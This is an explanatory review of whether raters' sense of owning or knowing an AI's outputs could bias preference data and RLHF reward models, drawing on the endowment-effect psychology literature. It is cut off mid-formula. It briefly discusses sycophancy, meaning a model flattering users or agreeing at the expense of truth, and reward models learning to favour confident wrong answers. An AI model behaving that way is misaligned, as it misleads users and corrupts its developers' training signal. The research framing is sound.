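# Mere-ownership effects in human preference data: do raters favour AI outputs they were assigned, prompted or already know, and does this bias reward models?

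## What are the mere ownership effect and preference data?

The mere ownership effect, which the psychologist James Beggan described in 1992, is people's tendency to rate an object more favourably when it is theirs, with nothing at stake in the rating. Preference data are people's ratings of a model's outputs, or choices between them, which AI developers use to train the model towards what people seem to like. These judgments are similar to those in the mere ownership effect because most raters gain or lose nothing by preferring one answer to another.

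Suppose two people read the same AI answer about how to descale a kettle. One is told that it comes from "your assistant", the other that it comes from "an assistant", and both rate it from 1 to 7. If, over many such pairs, the people told "your assistant" give higher ratings, the text cannot explain the difference. The label, as well as the quality of the answers, could then influence a model trained on those ratings. No published experiment seems to have tested this whole sequence, from random assignment of a model through ratings to a trained system, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate steps.

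### Three ways of studying ownership

Morewedge and Giblin's review, *Explanations of the endowment effect* (2015), treats differences between buyers and sellers, reluctance to trade and mere ownership effects as results of a single tendency for owners to value a good more than other people do. But researchers produce these results with different experiments, and the differences between the experiments matter for AI ratings.

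In the price paradigm, owners sell and others buy. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs to a random half of 59 students. For each price on a list from $0 to $9.50, owners marked whether they would sell and the rest marked whether they would buy. The experimenters then drew the price at random, so that nobody could gain by misstating a value. The median owner wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Only six mugs changed hands, compared with the 14 or 15 expected if ownership had made no difference. The same students had traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as theory predicts, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the mug result.

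The exchange paradigm does not use money. In the version that *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* describes, the experimenter first checks that a group of people is indifferent between two goods, then gives each remaining participant one of the two at random and later offers a swap. Kahneman and colleagues report a well-known test of this kind that Knetsch ran in 1989. In a class given mugs, 89% kept the mug when offered a chocolate bar in exchange. In a class given chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. In a third class, which was given neither and chose between the two, 56% picked the mug.

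In the mere ownership paradigm, experimenters give a good to randomly chosen participants, then ask all participants how much they like it. No transaction is involved. The encyclopedia article *Endowment effect* calls this design "more controversial" and notes that participants have no explicit incentive to reveal what they really think of the good.

The consequences of a careless answer show what that means. A student who values a mug at $4 but refuses to sell below $8 may carry it home on a day when the random price was $6, and is worse off for it. Someone who turns down a swap has to live with the chocolate. A person who circles 6 when 5 would have been more accurate loses nothing. (Some price studies use imaginary goods and have no stakes either, but there the missing stakes are a shortcut. In the mere ownership paradigm they are the design.)

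It seems premature to pool all this as evidence that owners like their things more. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, combined a meta-analysis with three laboratory experiments and found that ownership changed neither people's beliefs about an item's quality nor their beliefs about its proper market price. Sellers can hold out for a good deal without thinking any better of the mug. A gap between selling and buying prices is therefore weak evidence about how the same people would score an item on a rating scale, which is much closer to what AI annotators fill in.

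Ziano, Yao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Impact of ownership on liking and value* that every endowment study is also a study of ownership, since sellers own what they sell, but many ownership studies involve no selling. Their replications succeeded with some set-ups and failed with others. Białek, Gao and colleagues pooled 26 samples in *Owning leads to valuing* and found that ownership increased ratings and similar measures of value by an average of a little over half a standard deviation. They also warn that researchers often confuse the mere ownership effect with the endowment effect or with mere exposure, the liking that grows through repeated contact alone. "Endowment effect" below means only the reluctance to sell or swap.

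### From judgments to a reward model

Preference data enter AI training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The process usually begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. Four steps follow:

1. The developer takes a prompt and samples two or more responses to it from the model.
2. People judge the responses, most often by saying which they prefer.
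3. The developer fits a reward model to these judgments. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like that response.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The classic case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so a single person's ranking produced between six and 36 pairs. The ranking stage used about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once, by a team of about 40 people. Where labellers did judge the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

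Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. With equal scores the chance would be 50%. The penalty during training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty small, so a response that raters repeatedly pick over other good responses ends up with a high score.

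Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A rater's sense that an answer is "mine" therefore affects the comparison only if it makes them like one answer more without raising their liking for the other equally.

The formula does not include the reason A won. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using. These may not be the aspects the developer had in mind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a labeller who prefers a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or who rewards a wrong answer for sounding confident. Labellers might also favour an answer because it came from their own assistant.

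Developers now take many of their preference labels from other AI models or from automatic checks of correctness, which limits the effect of any such bias in human raters. The exact mix behind the leading systems is not public. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so bias in those comparisons can still affect it.

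### How close is the analogy?

The argument for expecting a mere ownership effect in preference data starts from how little annotators gain by choosing one answer over another, which puts them close to the position of someone rating a mug on a scale. Clients normally pay them whichever answer they pick, and they don't get to use it. Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and describe the work as "a paid job". Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so a contractor who preferred the worse of two drafts for a stranger's advertisement would never have to run it.

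Raters do have some incentives. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a test task, and people who expect such checks have a reason to take care. But these checks reward matching someone else's judgment, whereas an incentive-compatible procedure makes reporting one's own true valuation the best strategy. Agreement checks might discourage favouritism towards "my" model if the researchers doing the checking have no such attachment, but not if they share it.

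Some raters do keep what they choose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey above, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered a user two answers to the same request. It also describes how the image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures, and how such companies train on the selection. These users asked for the output and can go on to use it. Even paid labellers have a little at stake in longer conversations, because the exchange traditionally continues from the answer they chose, so a bad choice makes the next few turns worse. "No stakes" therefore describes standard single-prompt labelling fairly well, but other preference data less well.

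Thin evidence suggests that people can feel ownership of things they can't hold, such as a paragraph of text. In *Mere Ownership Effect Is Equally Pronounced in Material and Immaterial Objects* (Stefanczyk, Rokosz and Białek, 2021), 300 people played a detective game in which they or their partner held clues, and said how useful the clues were. Players favoured their own clues about as strongly when these were pieces of information as when they were physical objects. The game paid incentives, so it does not show whether the bias appears when nothing is at stake.

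The more serious weakness in the analogy is that annotators rarely receive anything. They see two responses, own neither and pick one. Knetsch put one class in the same position. He gave them nothing before they chose, 56% chose the mug, and he used that result as the baseline for measuring the effect of ownership. Kahneman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with money. People who already held a mug valued it at a median of $7.12. Choosing alone did not produce this high valuation. People who could choose between a mug and cash, and so faced objectively the same options as the owners, valued the mug at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers offered.

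Being told that something is yours may not be enough either. In informal pilot tests, the same team had the impression that physically handing over a good gave the most consistent endowment effect, and that a right to receive it later gave a weaker one. This is weak evidence, because it is only an impression about prices, reported in a footnote. Still, telling a rater "this is your assistant" is much more like promising a good for later than handing it over.

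An ownership bias can arise only if something connects the rater with one of the outputs, so an ordinary blind comparison looks more like the control condition of an ownership experiment than the treatment condition.

### Assignment, prior contact and authorship

Such a connection, or tie, can come about by assignment, when someone gives or attributes an output or a model to a rater who did nothing to choose or produce it, as in the kettle example. This is the tie that matches the mere ownership paradigm, and researchers can assign "your assistant" at random, so that a difference in ratings has few other explanations. Assignment is meant to create psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it, but a label on a screen might create very little of that feeling.

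Prior contact is a tie formed by using a model before rating it. The evidence here is harder to interpret. People who use a model every day may rate it highly because it has come to feel like theirs or because of mere exposure, but they may also have chosen it because it suits them, in which case the rating is accurate. Professional annotators acquire this tie without seeking it. Developers prefer to collect judgments on outputs from the model family they are currently training, and Lambert describes a typical data contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. An annotator on such a contract could read many answers from closely related models and might come to recognise their style even with the name hidden.

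Authorship is the tie a rater has to an output they prompted, selected or edited. It probably creates the strongest sense that an answer is one's own. Unlike a label or familiarity, it also comes with knowledge of what the prompt meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers, reading other people's prompts, could misjudge what the user had wanted. If prompt writers rate an answer higher than strangers do, part of the difference may come from better information, which a developer would lose by removing the difference. InstructGPT's data included some prompts that labellers had written themselves, so some may have rated answers to their own prompts.

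Whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers is an open question, which Lambert credits to the AI researcher John Schulman. The concern is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. A prompt that contains the writer's opinion encourages an answer that repeats it, and the writer is the person most likely to reward that answer. Having someone else judge the answers would remove that temptation, along with the rater's attachment to a prompt they wrote. But it makes longer conversations impractical to collect, because they have to continue in real time from the answer the rater chose.

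## How strong is the evidence that owning an object raises ratings of it?

Of the three ties, assignment has the most controlled evidence, starting with three experiments that Beggan published in 1992. In the first, Beggan gave some students a plastic insulator for cold drinks, then asked them and a group of non-owners to rate it. The owners rated it more favourably, though they had neither chosen it nor paid for it.

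Owners usually spend more time with an object than other people do, though, so mere exposure could explain the difference. A free gift might also raise ratings by putting people in a good mood. *When my object becomes me*, a later paper on the effects of ownership, recounts that Beggan argued against both explanations. From the second experiment, Beggan concluded that owners' greater contact with the object did not account for their higher ratings. The third experiment added a threat to participants' self-image, and owners' higher ratings appeared among the people who had experienced the threat. Beggan took this as a sign that people rate their belongings highly partly to feel good about themselves, since people have more reason to do so after a threat to their self-image.

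Later studies asked each person about their own things and other people's. In 1999, Beggan and two colleagues found that people linked more good traits with their own possessions than with other people's, according to *Ownership Effect Can Be a Result of Other-Derogation*. If people chose those possessions themselves, the preference may simply be accurate. The same article reports that De Dreu and van Knippenberg found people valued their own arguments more highly than quite similar arguments belonging to someone else, which is closer to the case of AI outputs.

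Comparing "mine" with "theirs" resembles preference data more closely than Beggan's first design does, because an annotator usually compares two answers. It can also capture a bias that lowers ratings of the other answer. In a 2014 brain-imaging study, Kim and Johnson found that the more people's liking rose for objects assigned to them, the more it fell for objects assigned to someone else. For a reward model, a lower rating of the other answer would have the same effect as a higher rating of the annotator's own.

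### How large is the effect?

The best single estimate comes from the preregistered meta-analysis by Białek and colleagues, who fixed their plan of analysis in advance and pooled 26 samples published before 2019, with 3,024 participants in all. Their average effect was $g \approx 0.57$, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.69. The statistic $g$ is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

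$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right) \times \frac{\text{owners' mean} - \text{non-owners' mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of participants, and the bracket corrects for small samples' tendency to overstate the ratio. It lowers the result by nearly 5% for a study of 18 people and by under 1% for one of 116, the average sample size in the meta-analysis.

If ratings on a 7-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.57 would be a little under 0.9 points. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen owner would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-owner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if ownership had no effect. This is large for an unintended bias. The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, so a new experiment with a different object could easily fall outside it.

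A meta-analysis can also overestimate an effect because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that found something, so the failures may be missing. Statisticians have several ways to estimate what the average would be without this bias, often by checking whether smaller studies report suspiciously large effects. Reassuringly, Białek and colleagues found that the ownership effect stayed distinguishable from zero under most of these adjustments, though not all.

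Small studies may overstate the ownership effect. Ziano and colleagues point to two experiments with 22 and 18 participants that found effects of 1.19 and 0.94 standard deviations. Two larger experiments, with 149 and 231 participants, found effects of 0.007 and 0.39. With two groups of 11 people, a difference must reach nearly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant effect in a study that small will tend to look very large.

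The result of 0.007 comes from Barone, Shimp and Sprott, who tried in 1997 to repeat and extend Beggan's work and found weak to no support for it. They suggested that the effect might "simply represent a form of experimenter bias". Owners in these studies are rating a present from the person asking the question, so they may be polite or pick up on what the researcher hopes to find. An annotator who reads "your assistant" could likewise take the phrase as a hint about which answer the client wants to win, and the ratings would shift without any feeling of ownership.

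Białek and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of a study that make the effect larger or smaller. The strongest was whether the study used a replica. The effect differed from zero in every category they examined, but they call both the moderator analyses and their overall conclusion only suggestive.

Replications provide only limited support. Ziano and colleagues' clearest success was with the name-letter effect, which Jozef Nuttin described in the 1980s. They asked 311 Americans to choose their six favourite letters. On average, people picked a given letter 40% of the time if it was in their first name and 20% of the time if it wasn't. This preference is strong even though nothing was at stake, but the letters weren't randomly assigned, and people have spent their lives reading and writing their own names. The team's other replications asked people to price imaginary cameras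 and wine. None repeated Beggan's procedure of giving people a small object and asking them to rate it.

The average effect is most likely real and somewhat smaller than 0.57. Whether it would carry over to text depends a good deal on what causes it.

### Self-enhancement and self-association

Beggan attributed the effect to self-enhancement, the wish to see oneself in a good light. If people see their possessions as part of themselves, thinking well of their mug is a way of thinking well of themselves. The effect should then grow when people have reason to doubt themselves, and Beggan's third experiment suggested that it does.

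A related explanation in Ye's *When Objects Become Part of Self* (2014) relies on mental association instead of that motive. Ownership links the object with the self, most people feel positively about themselves, and some of that feeling spreads to the object. Ye cites a 2007 study by Gawronski, Bodenhausen and Becker, in which people's automatic reactions to themselves correlated with their automatic reactions to objects they owned, but not to objects they didn't own. Chatterjee, Irmak and Rose (2013) note that this account doesn't involve the prospect of losing the object. It is therefore a better candidate for explaining ratings made when nothing is at stake than any theory in which owners are guarding against a loss.

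The two explanations make different predictions about people who feel bad about themselves. Self-enhancement implies that people should rate their possessions more highly after a failure, to compensate, whereas they should rate them lower if feelings merely spread from the self to the object. Beggan's third experiment supports the first prediction. But Ye also describes work by Walther and Trasselli, who gave people false feedback about themselves and arbitrarily associated them with a fictitious person. The feedback, good or bad, then carried over to their opinion of that person, as the second explanation predicts. Both processes may well operate, to different degrees in different experiments.

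One small result counts against the association account. Psychologists often use liking for one's own initials and name letters as an indirect measure of self-esteem, so on that account people who like those letters more should also value their possessions more. Ziano and colleagues found no such pattern. The correlation between name-letter preference and asking price was −0.16 among participants who imagined owning a camera and 0.02 among those who imagined owning wine. This is not a very good test, because the prices were for imaginary goods.

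Ownership may also change what traits people see in an object, apart from how much they like it. Weiss and Johar (2013), in *Egocentric Categorization and Product Judgment*, found that people judged products they owned to share their own traits, such as masculinity, and products they handled but did not own to have the opposite traits. This happened even when ownership was randomly assigned and so gave people no information about the product. A reward model might learn a bias of this kind. For example, raters who think of themselves as blunt could find "their" assistant refreshingly blunt and the other one evasive, and the developer would see only a preference for directness.

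If objects become part of the self, people might also credit themselves with the objects' qualities. *When my object becomes me* tests this with reading material. Students who were due to give a presentation received a reading package on their topic, wrote their names on the cover and put it under their desks unopened. A second group received only the administrative handouts that both groups got. After a ten-minute talk about university policy, the owners' average rating of their own knowledge of the topic had risen from 2.89 to 3.67 on a 7-point scale, while the other group's had risen from 2.67 to 2.89. The owners scored 4.44 out of 10 in a surprise quiz and the others 4.37, so the owners' larger rise in self-ratings did not reflect greater knowledge.

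The groups in that experiment were whole tutorial classes, which weakens the comparison, and each had 27 people left after exclusions. Still, the students had not read any of the package, so the quality of the writing could not have affected their ratings.

### Better memory for one's own things

Memory may also explain the higher ratings. People tend to remember information about themselves better than information about others, and this seems to extend to things they own. If owners remember more of an object's features, they have more to draw on when they rate it.

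Smith, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the ownership effect in adults with and without autism*, show that even temporary ownership of an item can improve memory for it, though only slightly. They gave 100 students 148 picture cards of supermarket items and told them that, during the experiment, they owned the cards with one border colour and the experimenter owned the rest. The students sorted the cards into two shopping baskets, then took an unexpected test in which they had to recognise them among 74 new ones. After a correction for false alarms, they recognised 54.7% of their own items and 52.5% of the experimenter's.

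The average difference was statistically significant, but only 52 of the 100 students remembered their own items better, about what one would expect if ownership made no difference. In the 40-person study that Smith and colleagues set out to repeat, 95% of participants remembered their own items better. The team attributes the gap to slightly different instructions, the larger sample and differences in who took part.

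Even a strong memory advantage would not by itself raise ratings, because an owner who remembers more about a mug will also remember the chip in its handle. Memory could explain the mere ownership effect only if owners recalled good features in particular or the objects were mostly good. Memory therefore seems more likely to strengthen a favourable view of a decent object than to create that view.

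### Could cognitive dissonance explain the results?

Watson and Winkelman (2005), in *'Perceived ownership' or cognitive dissonance?*, suggest that cognitive dissonance, rather than ownership itself, may explain the earlier findings, including Beggan's. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their attitudes, and one way to relieve it is to change the attitude. For example, someone who takes a free drink insulator despite thinking it ugly could resolve the inconsistency by deciding that it isn't so ugly. From a study with 73 volunteers, 66 of them women, Watson and Winkelman concluded that accepting ownership of something one had earlier viewed negatively was enough to raise ratings of it, but that ownership alone was not.

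This result should be taken seriously, because the objects in ownership experiments are often trinkets that few participants would have chosen. But its evidence that ownership alone had no effect is weak. If the true effect is 0.57, as in the meta-analysis, a comparison of two equal groups using all 73 people would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. With groups of 24, the chance falls to about one in two. A study of this size could therefore easily miss a real effect, and 26 pooled samples are much better evidence on whether there is one.

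The meta-analysis has less of an advantage in explaining why the effect exists, because pooling makes an average more precise but doesn't remove a flaw that the pooled experiments share. If many of them gave participants objects they had a low opinion of, dissonance could have contributed to the average of 0.57, and more samples of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

An experiment that varies how appealing the object is would separate the explanations. If dissonance causes the effect, people should warm most to things they dislike. If good feelings about the self spread to the object, people should most easily link themselves with things that are already pleasant. Ye ran something close to this test. Across five experiments, participants received one of two appealing or unappealing objects as a gift. Some got a randomly selected object and others chose for themselves. Ye then measured how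 closely participants associated the object with themselves by how quickly they responded in a priming task.

When the gift was random, only appealing objects became linked with the self, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dissonance drove the process. When people chose, even an unappealing object became linked with the self, but Ye's further results traced this to how people thought about the options before choosing, not to justification afterwards. Ye measured associations rather than ratings in these comparisons, so the experiments don't directly refute Watson and Winkelman. But they make it hard to believe that dissonance alone explains the effect for objects people receive at random. People who receive an object this way also have little to justify, because they didn't make the decision.

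### Is it ownership, or having the thing in your hands?

In most experiments the owners hold the object and the non-owners don't, so the effects of legal ownership and physical possession can't be told apart. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, separated the two. Their first experiment involved 99 students in Singapore. About half had a chocolate bar on their desks for 15 to 30 minutes, with instructions not to eat it, and the others only saw one at the end. Within each group, some learned they now owned a bar and could swap it for money, while the rest learned they could choose between a bar and money. Everyone then chose repeatedly between the chocolate and rising sums, and one of those choices would count.

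Students who had possessed the bar valued it at an average of 1.72 Singapore dollars, against 1.35 for those who hadn't. Students who were told they owned it valued it at 1.60, against 1.47 for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked how much people felt they owned the bar, "even if you don't legally own it". The average on a 7-point scale was 4.34 for students who had possessed the bar and 2.60 for those who hadn't. Legal ownership had no detectable effect on this feeling.

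A second experiment used university mugs and 96 students, and cut the period of possession to a minute or two. The pattern was the same:

| | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the mug, by possession | $3.84 | $3.00 |
| Value of the mug, by legal ownership | $3.58 | $3.30 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–7), by possession | 3.54 | 2.48 |

In both experiments, people who had held the object felt more as if it were theirs, and this feeling statistically accounted for the higher value they placed on it.

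These results come from choices with real consequences, so they may not apply to ratings on a scale. Legal ownership could also still matter. Its effect was about 0.15 standard deviations in each experiment, roughly a third of the effect of possession, and with fewer than 100 people, neither experiment could rule out a much larger effect. But the results do give reason to doubt that a label can create psychological ownership. Reb and Connolly told people in their ownership condition that the object was theirs, and this did not increase their feeling of owning it.

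Touch seems to work in the same way. Joann Peck and Suzanne Shu reported in 2009 that touching an object increased people's sense that it was theirs, whether or not they legally owned it. Among non-owners, imagining touching it could have a similar effect. How much people valued the object depended on this sense of ownership and on whether it was pleasant to touch. Ziano and colleagues list Peck and Shu's first experiment among the larger studies, with 231 participants and an effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

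However, physical contact with the product isn't always necessary. In two experiments, Sen and Johnson (1997), in *Mere-Possession Effects Without Possession in Consumer Choice*, found that people who merely held a coupon for a product became more likely to prefer it to its competitors in real choices. They explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, because passing over the product means wasting the coupon. This explanation may not apply to an annotator who reads "your assistant", since the annotator has nothing comparable to waste.

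The wording of the question may matter as much as possession. In one experiment, Achtypi and colleagues asked participants to place a water bottle on a scale of all the water bottles on the market, from worst to best. The 47 owners, who had received their bottle before a separate task of about ten minutes, put it at the 35th percentile on average. The 43 non-owners put it at the 30th, and the difference was not significant. Owners gave higher figures when asked for the lowest and highest quality the bottle might plausibly have, so ownership may have raised their judgment slightly. Asking annotators which answer is more accurate or more helpful is closer to this question than to "how much do you like it?", so the bias might be smaller there.

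### What the mechanisms predict for text on a screen

If feelings of ownership come mainly from physical possession, assigning a model to an annotator should have almost no effect. Reb and Connolly cite other sources of this feeling, such as controlling a thing, becoming familiar with it and investing oneself in it. Telling an annotator that a model is "your assistant" provides none of these, whereas prompting and editing an answer involves control and investment, and using a model for months makes it familiar.

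If self-enhancement explains the ownership effect, raters should favour any answer they feel reflects on them, even without a physical object to own. That feeling is more plausible for an answer they helped to write than for one a computer assigned to them. The bias should also be stronger after a blow to their confidence, so an annotator who has just failed a quality check might rate "their" model more favourably than one who has passed.

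If the cause is association, a label of ownership could be enough, because students in Smith and colleagues' experiment remembered groceries slightly better when they owned them only for the length of the experiment. Ye's results suggest that the label would help only good answers. It would then mainly distort comparisons between two decent answers, where a small bias can easily change the choice.

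If dissonance explains the effect, it should mainly raise ratings of poor answers. Dissonance should arise when raters have committed themselves to something they doubt, for instance by choosing a mediocre reply and continuing the conversation from it, and should have little effect on people who merely receive a label. An experiment that randomly labelled both good and poor answers "your assistant" could therefore help to distinguish the two explanations.

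Memory should matter least, because raters normally have both answers in front of them when they judge. It could play some part in long conversations, or when people rate a model hours after using it, but they would then also remember its mistakes better.

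## What changes when raters have money at stake?

Participants in Beggan's experiments lost nothing by overrating a drink insulator. Economists tend to distrust such ratings, so to measure what a good is worth to someone, they use an incentive-compatible procedure, in which people do best by reporting their true valuation. The usual choice is one that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964.

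Suppose a student values a mug at $4. The student names the highest price they would pay. The experimenter then draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the drawn price is at or below the named price, the student buys the mug at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. The named price affects whether the student gets the mug, but not what they pay for it.

Naming $6 instead of $4 changes the outcome only if the draw falls between the two. If the draw is $5, the student pays $5 for a mug worth $4 to them. Naming $2 changes the outcome only if the draw falls between $2 and $4. If the draw is $3, the student misses a mug they would have bought at that price. Naming $4 avoids both mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a seller, who names the lowest price they would accept and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

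The cost of a wrong answer is easy to work out. If every price from zero to $R$ is equally likely, someone who values the mug at $v$ but names $b$ loses on average

$$\frac{(b - v)^2}{2R}$$

With random prices of up to $10, misstating one's true valuation by $2 costs 20 cents on average, and misstating it by $1 costs only 5 cents, so the incentive to be truthful is weak for small errors. In Kahneman and colleagues' random-price experiment, the median owner asked for $5.75. If that owner would have accepted $4 for the mug, asking for too much cost them about 16 cents on average. Some people might not notice such a small penalty, or might not work out that it exists.

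### A truthful report of a changed value

In this procedure, a person's "true" valuation is whatever the good is worth to them at that moment. If owning the mug has raised its value to the student from $4 to $6, the truthful report is $6. Asking for only $4 would now cost the student 20 cents on average, because they would sometimes sell the mug for less than it is worth to them.

Money at stake therefore discourages misreporting, such as being polite to the experimenter, answering carelessly or habitually asking for more than one expects to get. It would be a good way to test Barone and colleagues' suspicion that owners give high ratings partly to please the researcher. But it does not undo a change in how much people value the item. If people come to like a mug more because it is theirs, they will pay more to keep it, and even a perfectly designed procedure will record the higher figure.

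Experiments with money provide limited evidence about unpaid ratings. If owners' favouritism disappears when misreporting would lose them money, it probably reflected how they answered rather than what they liked. If it survives, owners may like their outputs more, but the favouritism could also come from something that affects only transactions, such as a dislike of giving things up.

### Mug markets

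Kahneman and colleagues considered whether bargaining habits produce the gap between selling and buying prices. Outside the laboratory, sellers often gain by overstating the least they would accept, and buyers by understating the most they would pay. People might do the same in an experiment where it doesn't help them.

In an experiment at Cornell University, 44 students first traded tokens, each of which the experimenter would redeem for a sum printed on the holder's form. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of three markets, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. Half the students then received mugs that sold for $6 in the university bookstore, and they traded the mugs under the same rules in four more markets, one of which would count. The students made only about a fifth of the trades that theory predicted. The median selling price was more than twice the median buying price, and the gap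 did not narrow from the first market to the last.

Across this experiment and three others like it, participants made 91% of the expected trades in tokens and 31% of the expected trades in mugs, pens and cardboard binoculars. When participants bargained in pairs, 29 of 35 pairs agreed on a price for a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other person, but only seven agreed on a price for a chocolate bar. About 17 or 18 trades in the chocolate bar would be expected if owning it made no difference to how much people valued it.

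The tokens are a less convincing control for habit than for confusion. Someone deciding what a mug is worth may settle on a range, say $3 to $6, and then answer from the top of the range as a seller and from the bottom as a buyer, whereas a token has its value printed on it, so there is no range to choose from.

### Can training remove the gap?

*The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) tested whether the gap between selling and buying prices comes from participants' misunderstanding. The study combined precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. Participants answered anonymously, received extensive training in a modified Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and practised with real payments before pricing a mug. Under these conditions, selling prices were not significantly higher than buying prices.

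Many readers took this to mean that poor instructions caused the endowment effect. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) objected that the published paper had left out some of the study's data. In the 14 paid practice rounds, participants had priced lottery tickets, and sellers asked for more than buyers offered. Isoni and colleagues reran the experiment and again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries.

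*Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2010), circulated as a reply, argues that the lottery rounds were training and could not serve as a test, because the participants had not yet learned the procedure. The simplest rounds, in which the "lottery" paid a fixed sum for certain, provide good evidence for this. A ticket that always pays 20 pence is worth 20 pence, yet 28% of Isoni and colleagues' participants gave a price for it that made no sense. The average over the four rounds of this kind was about 23%, compared with 3% or 4% in the original study.

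The procedure is incentive-compatible in theory, but nearly a quarter of participants wrongly answered a question with an obvious right answer, even though they stood to lose money by it. Financial stakes discourage misreporting only in people who understand how their answers affect what they get.

Plott and Zeiler also found that, in Isoni and colleagues' data on uncertain lotteries, sellers priced a ticket at or above its best possible prize more often than buyers did (7.3% of the time against 3.8%), while buyers more often priced it at or below its worst possible prize (14% against 1.8%). They conjecture that being asked to sell a ticket makes people expect it to win, and being asked to buy one makes them expect it to lose. In the published version of their reply, they maintain that all the mug data count against the theory that ownership reshapes preferences.

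This is a reasonable defence of the 2005 result, but it is less reassuring for anyone who collects ratings. If holding a ticket makes people more optimistic about it, ownership is affecting their judgment, whether or not economists classify the change as a preference. An annotator who became more optimistic about the accuracy of "their" assistant would also rate it higher.

The mug gap may have vanished for other reasons. Isoni and colleagues suggest that cash paid at the start made buyers more willing to spend, though Plott and Zeiler cite one study that found no gap without such a payment and another that found a gap with one. Another possibility is that buyers, like sellers, had a mug in front of them. If possession raises a mug's value, as Reb and Connolly's experiments suggest, giving everyone a mug would close the gap by raising the buyers' prices. *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay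 More?* (Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd, 2025) describes a 2011 experiment by Koh and Wong that kept the training but did not let buyers hold the mug, and the gap returned. Koh and Wong also presented the sale as a loss and removed hints about value from the training, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried to repeat the 2005 experiment in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* and could not reproduce its result. Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the gap in ordinary experiments, but nobody seems to have shown that it accounts for all of it.

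### When the owner's good really is worth more

Plott and Zeiler propose a further explanation that doesn't involve mistakes. Their enhancement effect theory holds that the way people acquire a good, or their experience of owning it, can add features that have value. If an experimenter announces that the mug is a gift, the seller, unlike the buyer, is pricing a present from someone who will see whether they part with it. People who sell a house are giving up the place where their memories were made. Car owners know how their own car behaves and may sensibly prefer it to an identical one that a stranger has driven.

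Incentives cannot separate these cases from bias, because an honest owner would report the higher value in all of them. The car is the most useful comparison for AI. Someone who has learned which questions a model handles badly may get better results from it than a newcomer would. The model is then worth more to that person, but its answers are no better for anyone else. That person's truthful valuation would therefore mislead a developer deciding which model to release to the public.

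### Experience and expectations

Kahneman and colleagues found no sign of learning over four or five markets, but people who trade for a living may behave differently. John List reported in 2004 that reluctance to trade may shrink or disappear among people with market experience. In *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Disparity*, Kling, List and Zhao found that market experience weakened the behavioural anomaly that, in their model, contributes to the gap between buying and selling prices.

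People who get attached to their things may be less likely to become traders, so comparing traders with other people doesn't prove that trading experience weakens the effect. But Engelmann and Hollard reported in 2010 that the effect could also shrink among laboratory participants they had trained to trade, which makes a causal role for experience more likely.

Why would experience help? One suggestion is that dealers don't expect to keep what they hold. This fits a theory that the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin published in 2006. In most accounts of loss aversion, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point:

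$$\mu(x) = \begin{cases} \eta x & \text{if } x > 0 \\ \eta \lambda x & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

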